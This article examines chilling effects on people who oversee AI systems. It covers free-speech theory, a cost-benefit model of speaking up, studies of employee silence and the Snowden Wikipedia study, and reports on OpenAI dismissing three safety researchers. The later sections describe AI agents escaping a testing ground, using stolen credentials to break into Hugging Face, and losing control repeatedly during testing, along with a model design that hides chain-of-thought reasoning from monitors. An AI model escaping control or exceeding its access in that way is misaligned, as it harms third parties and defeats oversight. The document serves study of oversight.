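# Chilling effects on the humans responsible for overseeing AI systems

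## The people who oversee AI systems and what a chilling effect is

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from legitimate action because they fear the personal consequences. The term comes from American free-speech law, where it refers to speakers keeping quiet about lawful subjects for fear of a lawsuit or prosecution. The people who oversee artificial intelligence can face a similar choice. A researcher who finds that a model behaves dangerously may worry that a blunt report will end their career at the company. An outside auditor may worry about losing the client. If either one softens or drops a finding, the executives and officials who depend on them may believe somebody checked the system and found nothing wrong.

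Oversight staff are the people whose job is to test, audit, monitor, supervise or stop an AI system, inside or outside the company that built it. The public depends on them because it can check little about these systems itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that many details of AI safety and security are confidential, often for good reason, and that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

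### Five groups of oversight staff

Safety researchers inside AI companies see the systems most closely. They test models before release, study how models could cause harm, and advise the executives who decide whether to release them. Most can publish only with the company's approval. They can lose not only salary and shares but also the resources they need to do their work. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an article on the technology news site TNW, lists several such losses at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team and pledged it 20% of its computing power, but it dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. The AGI Readiness team (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) ended that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI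 disbanded a successor to Superalignment in February 2026, after 16 months. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, though OpenAI denied having disbanded it, according to TNW. Companies reorganise for many reasons, and none of these changes proves that OpenAI was punishing anyone, but a safety researcher can evidently keep a job and still lose the team and computing power it requires.

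Red-teamers attack or misuse an AI system on purpose to find its faults. The US government formally established the practice during the Cold War to test military scenarios, and computer security specialists later adopted it. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes a workforce of permanent employees, contracted experts, crowd workers, volunteers and ordinary users. They risk different reprisals. A contracted expert may not be hired again, while a volunteer who probes a public product without permission may lose their account or face a legal claim. Non-disclosure agreements hide much of this work, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues knew of few studies, if any, of red teaming itself. The work itself can also be harmful, because red-teamers who provoke racist or sexist output have to read it, and repeated exposure to such material has caused psychological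 harm among content moderators.

Third-party evaluators, such as the independent non-profit METR, are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety practices. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Chan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate and that METR released a detailed report in late August. An investigation of that depth requires access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. An evaluator paid by the developer may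 lose its next contract if its findings are critical. Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers depends on them for future access.

Operators use or supervise an AI system at work and can accept or override its output. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans with detection software and a benefits officer who receives a fraud score with each application. Operators can stop a wrong output before anyone acts on it, but usually only in the case in front of them. The organisation that employs them also chose the system.

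Government examiners test or inspect AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models largely by agreement with the companies that make them. The European Commission's AI Office has stronger legal backing because the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require restrictions on them. Developers don't pay examiners' salaries, but examiners may depend on a developer for cooperation or hope to work for it later.

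| Group | What it can do | Who pays it | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers inside AI companies | Report internally and advise on release; publish with approval; seldom block | The developer | Job, shares, team, computing power, access to unreleased models |
| Red-teamers | Report faults to the developer; publish if the contract or terms of use allow | The developer or a contractor; nobody, for volunteers | Further work, accounts, legal safety |
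| Third-party evaluators and auditors | Report to the developer; publish within the access contract; no power to block | The developer, or donors | Access, clients, income |
| Operators | Override single outputs; sometimes halt the system | The employer that uses the system | Good appraisals, promotion, job; blame if an override goes wrong |
| Government examiners | Report to officials; demand information or restrict a model where the law allows | The state | Developers' cooperation, political backing, later jobs in industry |

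People in the first three rows may know a great deal about a dangerous model but have no authority to stop its release. Their influence depends on telling someone else, so their willingness to speak is unusually important.

### Schauer's concept of the chilling effect

The legal scholar Paul Freund used the phrase "chilling effect" in a 1951 article, and it entered the US Supreme Court's free-speech opinions the following year, in a case about loyalty oaths for state employees. The classic illustration is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Alabama's libel law required critics of public officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim, at the risk of almost unlimited damages. Justice William Brennan reasoned that critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and withhold even true criticism, because they might doubt that they could prove it in court or might fear the expense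 of trying.

Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, developed this reasoning into a theory that legal scholars still treat as the leading one. Youn (2013), in *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action*, quotes the article's definition, under which a chilling effect occurs when government regulation deters people from activity that the First Amendment protects and that the regulation does not specifically target. An outright ban, such as a censor forbidding a film, falls outside this definition because it prevents the activity directly.

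Schauer also distinguished chilling from ordinary deterrence, which is often the whole purpose of a rule. He called deterrence "benign" when a libel law discourages deliberate lies, and "invidious" when the same law discourages a newspaper from printing a true story. The invidious kind works through uncertainty as well as fear. According to the theory, as Penney (2022) explains it in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, people who know that their conduct is lawful must still consider the chance that a court will wrongly decide otherwise, and the cost of defending themselves even if they win. A vague rule therefore chills more than a clear one.

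The distinction also applies to a confidentiality agreement at an AI company. The agreement has a legitimate target, such as an employee who would sell the model to a competitor. Suppose its wording is so broad that a safety researcher cannot tell whether it also covers a conversation with the company's own outside evaluator. If the researcher cancels the conversation to be safe, the agreement has chilled legitimate conduct outside its target.

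The concept is influential in American constitutional law but unsettled. In *Chill*, Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026) counted 839 Supreme Court cases that mention speech and the First Amendment, and found the word "chill" in 110 of them, about 13%. Yet the Court has never fixed a test for when a chilling effect is enough to bring a case or to win one. The doctrine also concerns government action. Youn observes that speakers may fear private reactions too, including retaliation by an employer, but that these do not ordinarily raise a First Amendment issue. Most of the people in the table work for private organisations, so the constitutional doctrine gives them little protection, although Schauer's analysis still describes their situation.

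Penney criticises the theory as narrow and weakly supported. Penney argues that people who feel watched or unsure mostly conform. They may fall silent, but they also say and do what they think others expect. A reviewer who writes "no major concerns" because every earlier reviewer did fits this description. This is a chilling effect in the sense needed here if the reviewer fears personal harm, such as losing colleagues' respect, but not if the reviewer copies colleagues because they probably know better.

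In AI oversight, a chilling effect occurs when people withhold legitimate action because they fear personal harm, whether or not anyone meant to deter them. This definition is wider than Schauer's because the harm can come from an employer or a client, and the withheld action can be pressing a stop button as well as speaking.

Retaliation is harm done to someone because they raised a concern or used an oversight power. It often produces a chilling effect among those who watch it happen, but either can exist without the other. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement, while OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan reports. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who believe the firings were retaliation may keep quiet.

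### Self-censorship, quiet exit and deference

Self-censorship means leaving out, softening or not looking for a finding because of the expected personal consequences. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" inside the company on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. A researcher there who shelved a planned paper because they expected trouble would have been self-censoring, whereas a manager's refusal to allow the paper would have been censorship. This is one former employee's account, but the behaviour may not be confined to OpenAI. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. Not looking for a finding is the hardest form of self-censorship to detect, because a test that nobody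 ran leaves no result to compare, while a softened report can be checked against its earlier drafts if they survive.

A quiet exit is leaving an oversight job over a concern without telling those who could act on it. An example would be an evaluator who resigns because the company released a model that had failed a safety test, but tells everyone that it is time for a rest and never mentions the test to the board. Several recent departures were the opposite. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page public letter, one of the exits that Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes as "loud quitting". In September another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced on X that he had resigned because AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,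 2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed. Quiet exits are difficult to confirm because people who leave this way tend not to disclose their concerns. Kokotajlo suspected that others who left OpenAI shared his view that it was close to AGI and unready for it, but he could not speak for all of them. Public silence does not prove that an exit was quiet, since someone who says nothing to the press may have told the board everything.

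Deference means going along with a system, manager or client against one's own judgement because disagreeing is riskier. Suppose a benefits officer's software marks a claim as probable fraud, but the officer has read the file and believes the claimant. To approve the claim, the officer must write a justification, and a supervisor reviews how often each officer departs from the software's advice. Rejecting the claim takes one click and attracts no review, so the officer rejects it. An officer who rejected it because they trusted the software would be showing misplaced confidence instead, which protecting officers from blame would not correct.

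### Other reasons for silence

Oversight staff may have reasons other than fear for not objecting. An evaluator who says nothing before a company releases a new model may have weighed the risks and found them acceptable. Or the evidence may be too thin. If the model did something strange in two test runs out of a thousand, the evaluator may want to repeat the experiment before alarming anyone. Neither case is a chilling effect, although a frightened evaluator can use the need for more testing as a respectable excuse.

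Futility, the belief that speaking up would change nothing, silences people even when they feel safe. An evaluator whose last three warnings went unanswered may not bother with a fourth, and a promise of protection against dismissal will not help, because the evaluator isn't worried about being dismissed. Futility also makes fear more likely to silence people, since someone who expects no result from speaking up has little reason to accept even a small risk.

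Legitimate confidentiality is harder to separate from a chilling effect, because the same contract can produce both. A red-teamer who discovers a reliable way to extract weapon-making instructions from a model has good reason to keep the method from the public. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors need to protect such material, and suggest publishing redacted reports while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full version. A practical test is whether the finding still reaches someone with the knowledge and authority to act. Secrecy does no harm to oversight if a red-teamer tells only the developer and the developer fixes the fault, but it does if fear of the contract keeps the finding from the board as well as the public.

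These differences affect how much later evidence can prove. A company that receives no internal safety complaints may have contented staff or frightened ones. Courts have struggled with the same ambiguity. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court rejected a claim by people who said that army surveillance had chilled their political activity, holding that a "subjective" chill could not substitute for a specific objective harm. It repeated the point in 2013 against lawyers and journalists who had stopped discussing sensitive matters by telephone because the government might be listening. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky object that this misses the injury, since the conversations had stopped whether or not anyone was listening. Their objection has merit, but some researchers have also been cautious about claims of chill. Penney cites reviewers who found studies of chilling effects "scarce and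 scattered", and others who thought many legal claims about chill had a flimsy factual basis.

Researchers can learn more when the perceived risk of doing something changes and they can compare behaviour before and after. One study that Penney cites found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that collects less data than Google, rose after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013. The equivalent for AI oversight would be a company releasing its staff from non-disparagement agreements, in which they promise not to criticise it. If the same people then reported concerns they had held for months, fear of the contract would be a likely explanation for their earlier silence. Researchers can also use a survey to ask about motives directly, but they have to offer futility, agreement and doubt as possible answers alongside fear.

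## How perceived risk turns into inaction

An evaluator who finds a possibly dangerous fault in a model must decide whether to report it without knowing if the fault is real or how the company will react. Economists and psychologists often model such choices as weighing expected benefits against expected harms. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees about concerns they had kept from their bosses, and concluded that deciding whether to speak up resembles this calculation, although fear distorts it.

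### The decision to speak

In a simple version of the calculation, a person speaks if

p · v · B > r · C + e

Here p is the chance that the problem is real, v is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, and B is the value the person puts on preventing the harm. On the other side, r is the perceived chance of reprisal, C is what the person would lose from a reprisal, and e is the effort and social strain of speaking, which the person bears even if nobody retaliates.

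To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can evade its monitoring, and a 20% chance that a report would delay the release until somebody fixes the problem. The evaluator would give up $1,000,000 to prevent the harm, would lose $2,000,000 in pay and shares if the company retaliated, and values the effort and awkwardness of reporting at $5,000. The expected benefit of speaking up is 0.3 × 0.2 × $1,000,000, or $60,000. If the evaluator puts the chance of retaliation at 2%, the expected cost is $45,000 and they speak up. At 5%, the expected cost is $105,000 and they stay silent.

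| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of reprisal | $60,000 | $45,000 | Speaks |
| 5% chance of reprisal | $60,000 | $105,000 | Stays silent |
| 5% chance of reprisal, but speaking is twice as likely to work (v = 0.4) | $120,000 | $105,000 | Speaks |
| 5% chance of reprisal, but it would cost half as much (C = $1,000,000) | $60,000 | $55,000 | Speaks |
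| No chance of reprisal, but speaking almost never works (v = 0.01) | $3,000 | $5,000 | Stays silent |
| 2% chance of reprisal, but weaker evidence (p = 0.1) | $20,000 | $45,000 | Stays silent |

The evaluator has so much to lose that a rise of three percentage points in the perceived risk is enough to silence them. They stop speaking up at a perceived risk of 2.75%, and few people could say with confidence whether their own risk was above or below that, so an evaluator can withhold a warning even when the company has threatened nobody.

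Fear raises r or C, while futility lowers v. An evaluator who thinks a report has a 1% chance of working will not make it, even if reporting is perfectly safe. An attentive manager can make up for only some fear. Even an evaluator who was certain that a report would work would stay silent once they put the chance of reprisal above about 15%.

Weak evidence discourages people from speaking up, much as a sense of futility does. Early warnings are usually uncertain, so fear tends to suppress them first, often while the company could still fix the fault before release. An evaluator who speaks up also bears any reprisal alone, while most of the benefit goes to strangers, so silence can be sensible for the evaluator even when it is very bad for everyone else.

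The model leaves out other reasons people speak up or stay silent. Some people report a danger because they consider it their duty, and would do so at almost any risk. Others keep quiet out of loyalty. Eight of the 40 people in the interviews had held back partly to avoid hurting or embarrassing someone else. Somebody who has never contradicted a manager may stay silent out of habit, without weighing the risks. Emotion also affects how people judge those risks. Milliken and colleagues cite psychological research in which people more readily recalled information that matched their emotional state, such as fear, and suggest that frightened employees exaggerate the danger of speaking up. An operator deciding whether to override an AI system faces a comparable choice, though the risks differ.

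### How people come to expect reprisals

Most employees have never seen a record of how their employer treats people who raise concerns, so they have to estimate the risk of speaking up from what they see and hear, and from what they learned in earlier jobs.

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, proposed a theory of why whole workforces withhold information about problems, starting with how managers react to criticism. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the argument, they write that people find criticism threatening, and that managers consider it less accurate and less legitimate when it comes from subordinates. Managers may also believe that employees are self-interested, that those at the top know best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Managers with these beliefs ask for little feedback and treat objections as resistance to change. Employees talk to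 each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Some then become less committed to the organisation, which seems to confirm their managers' low opinion of them.

Morrison and Milliken give an example of how employees can come to believe that their organisation punishes critics, even without any retaliation. An employee voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues decide that the dissent was the cause, and the story spreads. The promotion may have gone to someone better qualified, but colleagues rarely have the information to tell.

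Rumour can also exaggerate a real risk, because a punishment attracts more attention than a concern that a manager resolved quietly. Suppose 50 employees have raised concerns and the company has punished one of them. The true rate of punishment is 2%, low enough that the evaluator in the worked case would speak. If colleagues hear about only five of the 50 cases, including the punishment, the rate appears to be 20%. A company that keeps successful reports confidential to protect the employees who made them may look more dangerous than it is.

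Vague rules raise perceived risk further because, as Schauer argued, people who cannot tell what a rule forbids see some risk even in conduct the company has never punished.

Some of the expectation arrives with the employee. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the unexamined beliefs that lead employees to think it unsafe or improper to speak up. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where people hesitated to offer even suggestions intended to help the company, and then used surveys to test whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere. They identified five:

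- A boss will take criticism of a process or product as personal criticism.
- One needs solid data or a solution before speaking.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up damages a career.

The belief that people need solid data before they speak up is especially a problem in AI safety, where a concern may begin as one strange result that the researcher can't yet explain. The rule against going over the boss's head discourages people from approaching the board, even if the company has invited them to.

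People who hold these beliefs may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, an article for workplace communicators, quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that reluctance to speak can feel like "a sense of inappropriateness" instead of intense fear. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, says employees absorb such beliefs over time from their dealings with authority. If so, a new AI company with a clean record may still hire people who learned to keep quiet elsewhere. A later paper, *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate*, proposes that teams and organisations come to share these beliefs too. It also questions the assumption, behind many attempts to overcome silence, that employees deliberately weigh the risks and effectiveness of speaking. Somebody who has absorbed a rule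 against contradicting the boss may never read the company's new whistleblowing policy.

### What employees say about their silence

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 part-time MBA students at a large urban university, all of whom worked full time, in industries including finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, and only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up in their current organisation.

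Twelve people said they had feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer". Eleven feared damaging relationships, ten thought that speaking up would make no difference, and nine feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion. Interviewees could give several reasons, and the differences are too small to rank them reliably, but people clearly feared more than formal punishment. One consultant worried less about promotion than about becoming "an outcast in the family".

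Milliken and colleagues suggest that being labeled a troublemaker could do lasting damage. Coworkers may interpret the person's ordinary questions as attempts to cause trouble, exclude them from discussions and cooperate with them less. The person's work then suffers because it depended on that cooperation, so a later poor appraisal may be accurate even though the process began with an unpopular concern. This is the most speculative part of the paper, as the researchers acknowledge, but it would explain why people fear labels so much.

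The interviews suggest that the social cost of speaking may be far higher than $5,000. A safety researcher relies on other teams for computing time, access to models and advance notice of releases. Colleagues can withdraw all of these without anyone deciding to retaliate. The evaluator in the worked case would stay silent even with no risk of dismissal if they valued these losses at $60,000 or more.

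The sample was small, and the participants had volunteered for a study of speaking up. Most of their concerns were fairly ordinary. Fifteen people mentioned the poor performance of a colleague or boss, 14 mentioned problems with how the organisation worked, and only eight mentioned ethics or fairness. People may take larger risks to speak up about a catastrophic danger than about a colleague's poor performance. The participants' explanations may also be incomplete, since it is easier to tell an interviewer that they were afraid than that they didn't care enough.

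### Conformity as a rival explanation

Penney's conformity theory holds that people who are unsure how to act mostly do what others seem to expect. This challenges the idea that chilling effects come mainly from fear of a penalty. *The Conforming Effect*, a law article about surveillance, drew on social psychology to argue that people conform even when they are unaware of it. Penney has since extended the theory in a book, *Chilling Effects* (2025).

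The two explanations imply different remedies. If evaluators keep quiet because they fear dismissal, credible protection should lead more of them to speak up. If they are following a norm, protection may change little until they see respected colleagues raising concerns. Conformity can also increase criticism. In a team where every reviewer routinely lists a model's faults, an uncertain newcomer will probably do the same.

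Recent experiments offer some support for Penney's view. In online studies in 2021 and 2023, Morales and Samahita (2025), in *Conformity and Silence*, asked Americans for their opinions on gender and race and whether they would let those opinions be published. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Participants with progressive views were more willing to publish. Participants who knew that publication was possible expressed less conservative views, shifting towards what Morales and Samahita identify as the prevailing norm rather than simply falling silent.

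However, this does not rule out fear, because people may follow a norm to avoid a backlash. A stranger's opinion about gender also differs greatly from an engineer's finding about a model. The explanations overlap in most workplaces, where the usual penalties for breaking a norm are exclusion and bad labels. The formula can include these penalties in the social cost e, but it cannot describe people who conform without noticing, because they make no decision to model.

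### When several people know

Having several witnesses to a problem is less of a safeguard when all of them are afraid to speak. If five witnesses decide independently and each has a 50% chance of speaking, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 3% (0.5⁵). If each has only a 10% chance of speaking, it rises to about 59% (0.9⁵).

Colleagues rarely decide independently whether to speak up, because they have the same manager, sign the same contracts and hear the same rumours. In a hypothetical team of five evaluators, everyone is relaxed half the time, when each has a 90% chance of speaking up, and frightened the other half, when each has a 10% chance. Each person still speaks up half the time on average, but the chance that all five stay silent is about 30%, compared with about 3% if they decided independently. Nearly all of that 30% comes from the frightened periods. Adding a sixth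 evaluator who shares the others' fears would help much less than adding someone with a different employer.

Of the 34 people who had kept a concern to themselves, 26 told Milliken and colleagues in interviews that others in the organisation knew about the issue and also felt uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to colleagues. One woman in financial services knew that a colleague had complained to the boss without success, and decided that trying would only damage her own reputation.

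Witnesses may also rely on one another to report. For any one of five witnesses, if each of the others has a 50% chance of speaking up, there is only about a 6% chance that none of them will, so each person can reasonably think their own report is unnecessary. If everyone reasons this way, nobody reports. However, a second or third report may persuade a manager who ignored the first, and a group is harder to dismiss as troublemakers than one person is.

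### Measuring silence after the Snowden disclosures

In the 2016 article *Chilling Effects*, Penney tried to measure a chilling effect by counting visits to Wikipedia before and after Snowden's surveillance disclosures of June 2013. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so a drop in visits to sensitive pages could indicate a chilling effect.

Penney selected 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords used by the US Department of Homeland Security, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney also asked 415 internet users to rate the topics, including how likely they would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62, which was higher than their other ratings of concern about the topics but below the middle of the scale.

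The analysis used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. In simplified form, the equation is

views = β0 + β1 · time + β2 · after + β3 · time since event + error

The term β0 is the starting level and β1 is the monthly trend before June 2013. The chilling effect, if there is one, should appear in β2, the sudden change at the event, and possibly in β3, the change in the trend afterwards. This model is better than comparing the averages before and after the event because it accounts for any trend that had already begun.

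Across all 48 articles, Penney estimated an immediate fall of more than 30%. Two wars in Gaza had caused large spikes in traffic to the article on Hamas, and without that article the fall was just under 25%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in the same month, so only roughly ten percentage points of the 25% fall could be attributed to surveillance. An earlier study of Google searches, which Penney used as a model, had found a fall of about 5% for sensitive terms.

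Penney then compared the 30 articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with articles about domestic security agencies and articles about infrastructure. Views of the sensitive articles immediately fell by about 26%, compared with 2% for the infrastructure articles. After Penney removed two security articles with extreme values, the estimated fall for that group was 19%, which was not statistically significant. Correcting for correlation between months reduced the estimate to 7%.

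Critics have questioned whether surveillance caused the decline. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised the study's care but noted that it counted only desktop visits while readers were moving to phones. A gradual move to phones could explain a declining trend, but it would not easily explain a sudden fall in one month.

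A more serious challenge came in a lawsuit by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, against the National Security Agency. Penney gave evidence for the foundation, and the Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to respond. *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) reports that traffic peaked before May 2013 for 35 of the 48 articles, and during that month for only two. Interest in some topics had jumped after the Boston Marathon bombing in April and then faded. Readers also visit less in summer, and six of the 15 months after the disclosures were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before. When Salzberg moved the supposed turning point to April or May, the same method still produced a statistically significant result. In data from 2015 to 2018, traffic had often returned to its earlier levels.

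Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that researchers normally combine data in such studies because individual articles fluctuate too much to show a trend. Salzberg had illustrated the argument with articles on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which readers had rated among the least sensitive. Traffic to the four articles rated most sensitive all fell sharply in June. Penney added that Salzberg had not tested whether an earlier turning point fitted the data better.

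Penney's defence of combining the data is persuasive, and knowing which month an article's traffic peaked is little help in judging whether it suddenly dropped later. But the four most sensitive articles were about improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, the topics in which interest was most likely to rise after a bombing in April and fade by June. It is therefore hard to tell whether readers avoided these articles or lost interest in them. The study is reasonable evidence that some readers avoided sensitive topics for a while, but weak evidence about how many did so or for how long. The court did not settle the matter. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*, it dismissed the case in December 2019 because the foundation had not presented enough evidence that the agency was monitoring its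 communications.

The same method would be harder to use at an AI company, because Penney had millions of page views, whereas a safety team may file a few reports a month. The number of problems also changes whenever the company trains a new model, so a fall in reports after a controversial dismissal could mean that staff were frightened or that the latest model was better.

### Why report counts and surveys mislead

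The number of reports a company receives depends on how many faults exist, how many staff notice, and how many of those they report. Suppose staff at one company notice 100 faults and report 20% of them, while staff at another notice 40 and report 80%. The first company receives 20 reports and the second 32. An executive or regulator who sees only these totals will think the second company's models are more dangerous, although its staff noticed fewer faults and reported most of them.

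In a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected well-led teams to make fewer errors, but the units that nurses rated more highly for leadership and teamwork had higher rates of detected errors. A researcher who visited the units without knowing their error rates found that staff discussed mistakes openly in some and feared blame in others. The most likely explanation is that the higher-rated units disclosed a larger share of their errors. Eight units are too few to settle the question, and nobody knew the true number of errors, but the study shows why a manager should not reward a team simply for having few reports.

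Asking people what they would do has a different weakness, because their answers may not match how they later act. A 2005 meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, covering 26 samples and 18,781 people, found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people said they would blow the whistle than to whether they did. Saying in a survey that one would report a dangerous model carries little risk. A company that asks its staff this question may learn more about their ideals than about how they will behave when the release date is close and their manager wants to go ahead.

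Questions about real events are more informative, such as whether an employee had a safety concern in the past year, whom they told, and what stopped them if they told nobody. An anonymous survey run by an outsider should also get franker answers than one run by the employee's own manager. A company could also plant a known number of faults in a model or its documentation and count how many staff report. If it plants 20 and receives eight reports, staff either missed or withheld the other 12. The company would still have to ask staff which faults they missed and which they withheld, and it can't learn from a fault that embarrasses nobody whether staff would report an embarrassing one.

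## Dismissals, investigations and self-censorship inside AI companies

Months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported the exchange, and twenty House Democrats later raised it in a letter to OpenAI. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the letter. The two employees were willing to speak up, but their warning seems to have had little effect. Colleagues who heard about the reply could reasonably have decided that a second warning would be futile.

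### The Hugging Face breach

In July, hundreds of AI agents, which can carry out long tasks without human direction, took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. They ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing. Chan reports that they used stolen credentials because they needed information for a task.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI, says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims, not a court's findings.

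According to Constantin, OpenAI announced in late October that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when the company replayed the incident. The result suggests that the two employees had identified an important gap, although a known attack is easier to detect.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, examine internal records of the incident. The Office of Rep. Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the congressional inquiries, dates METR's report to 26 August. METR called the investigation "brief", and many safety researchers asked for wider access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to expand access for outside evaluators. An employee who worked with METR that month had good reason to think the company approved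 of this work.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 September the technology news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. It described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans. Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of deception or other misbehaviour, so a model is harder to supervise when this reasoning is less visible. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source.

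Three of OpenAI's safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had started a cross-industry paper on preserving this kind of monitoring before they joined the company. Korbak had also investigated why it had become less effective for Astra-class models. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the investigation, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

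OpenAI reportedly found that the Signal chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on. This setting deletes messages after a set time, so an investigator can't later check what the sender disclosed. That gave the company grounds for suspicion, although many people use the setting for ordinary privacy. Greenblatt's employer was one of two organisations that OpenAI had given access to its records, so the messages could have been part of approved work or a breach of the rules, and nobody has published them.

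The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. An OpenAI spokesperson said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Campaigners were already calling the dismissals retaliation that evening, as the headline of Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) indicates. The researchers published their own account a week later.

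That account came on 8 October in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they acted within the company's working norms and that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. Each researcher also posted on X about the reason OpenAI had given.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
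|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring of models' reasoning; METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation | The way Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was the job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation |
| Balesni | Tests for misaligned behaviour; commitments between companies to keep models monitorable; the Hugging Face investigation | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and executives knew of the work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
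| Wang | Co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given Wang access for recruiting and failed to remove it on request; Wang opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave the reason orally, without saying which messages were at fault, and that a security guard then took Korbak's badge. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". The three denied being The Information's source, and pointed out that the article had undermined their work on limits for models that humans cannot monitor. They had also heard a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised this accusation with them.

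OpenAI rejected this account. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company attributes the firings to "a thorough investigation" that found violations of clear policies. It told NPR that the three had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI released, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping external auditors inside the company.

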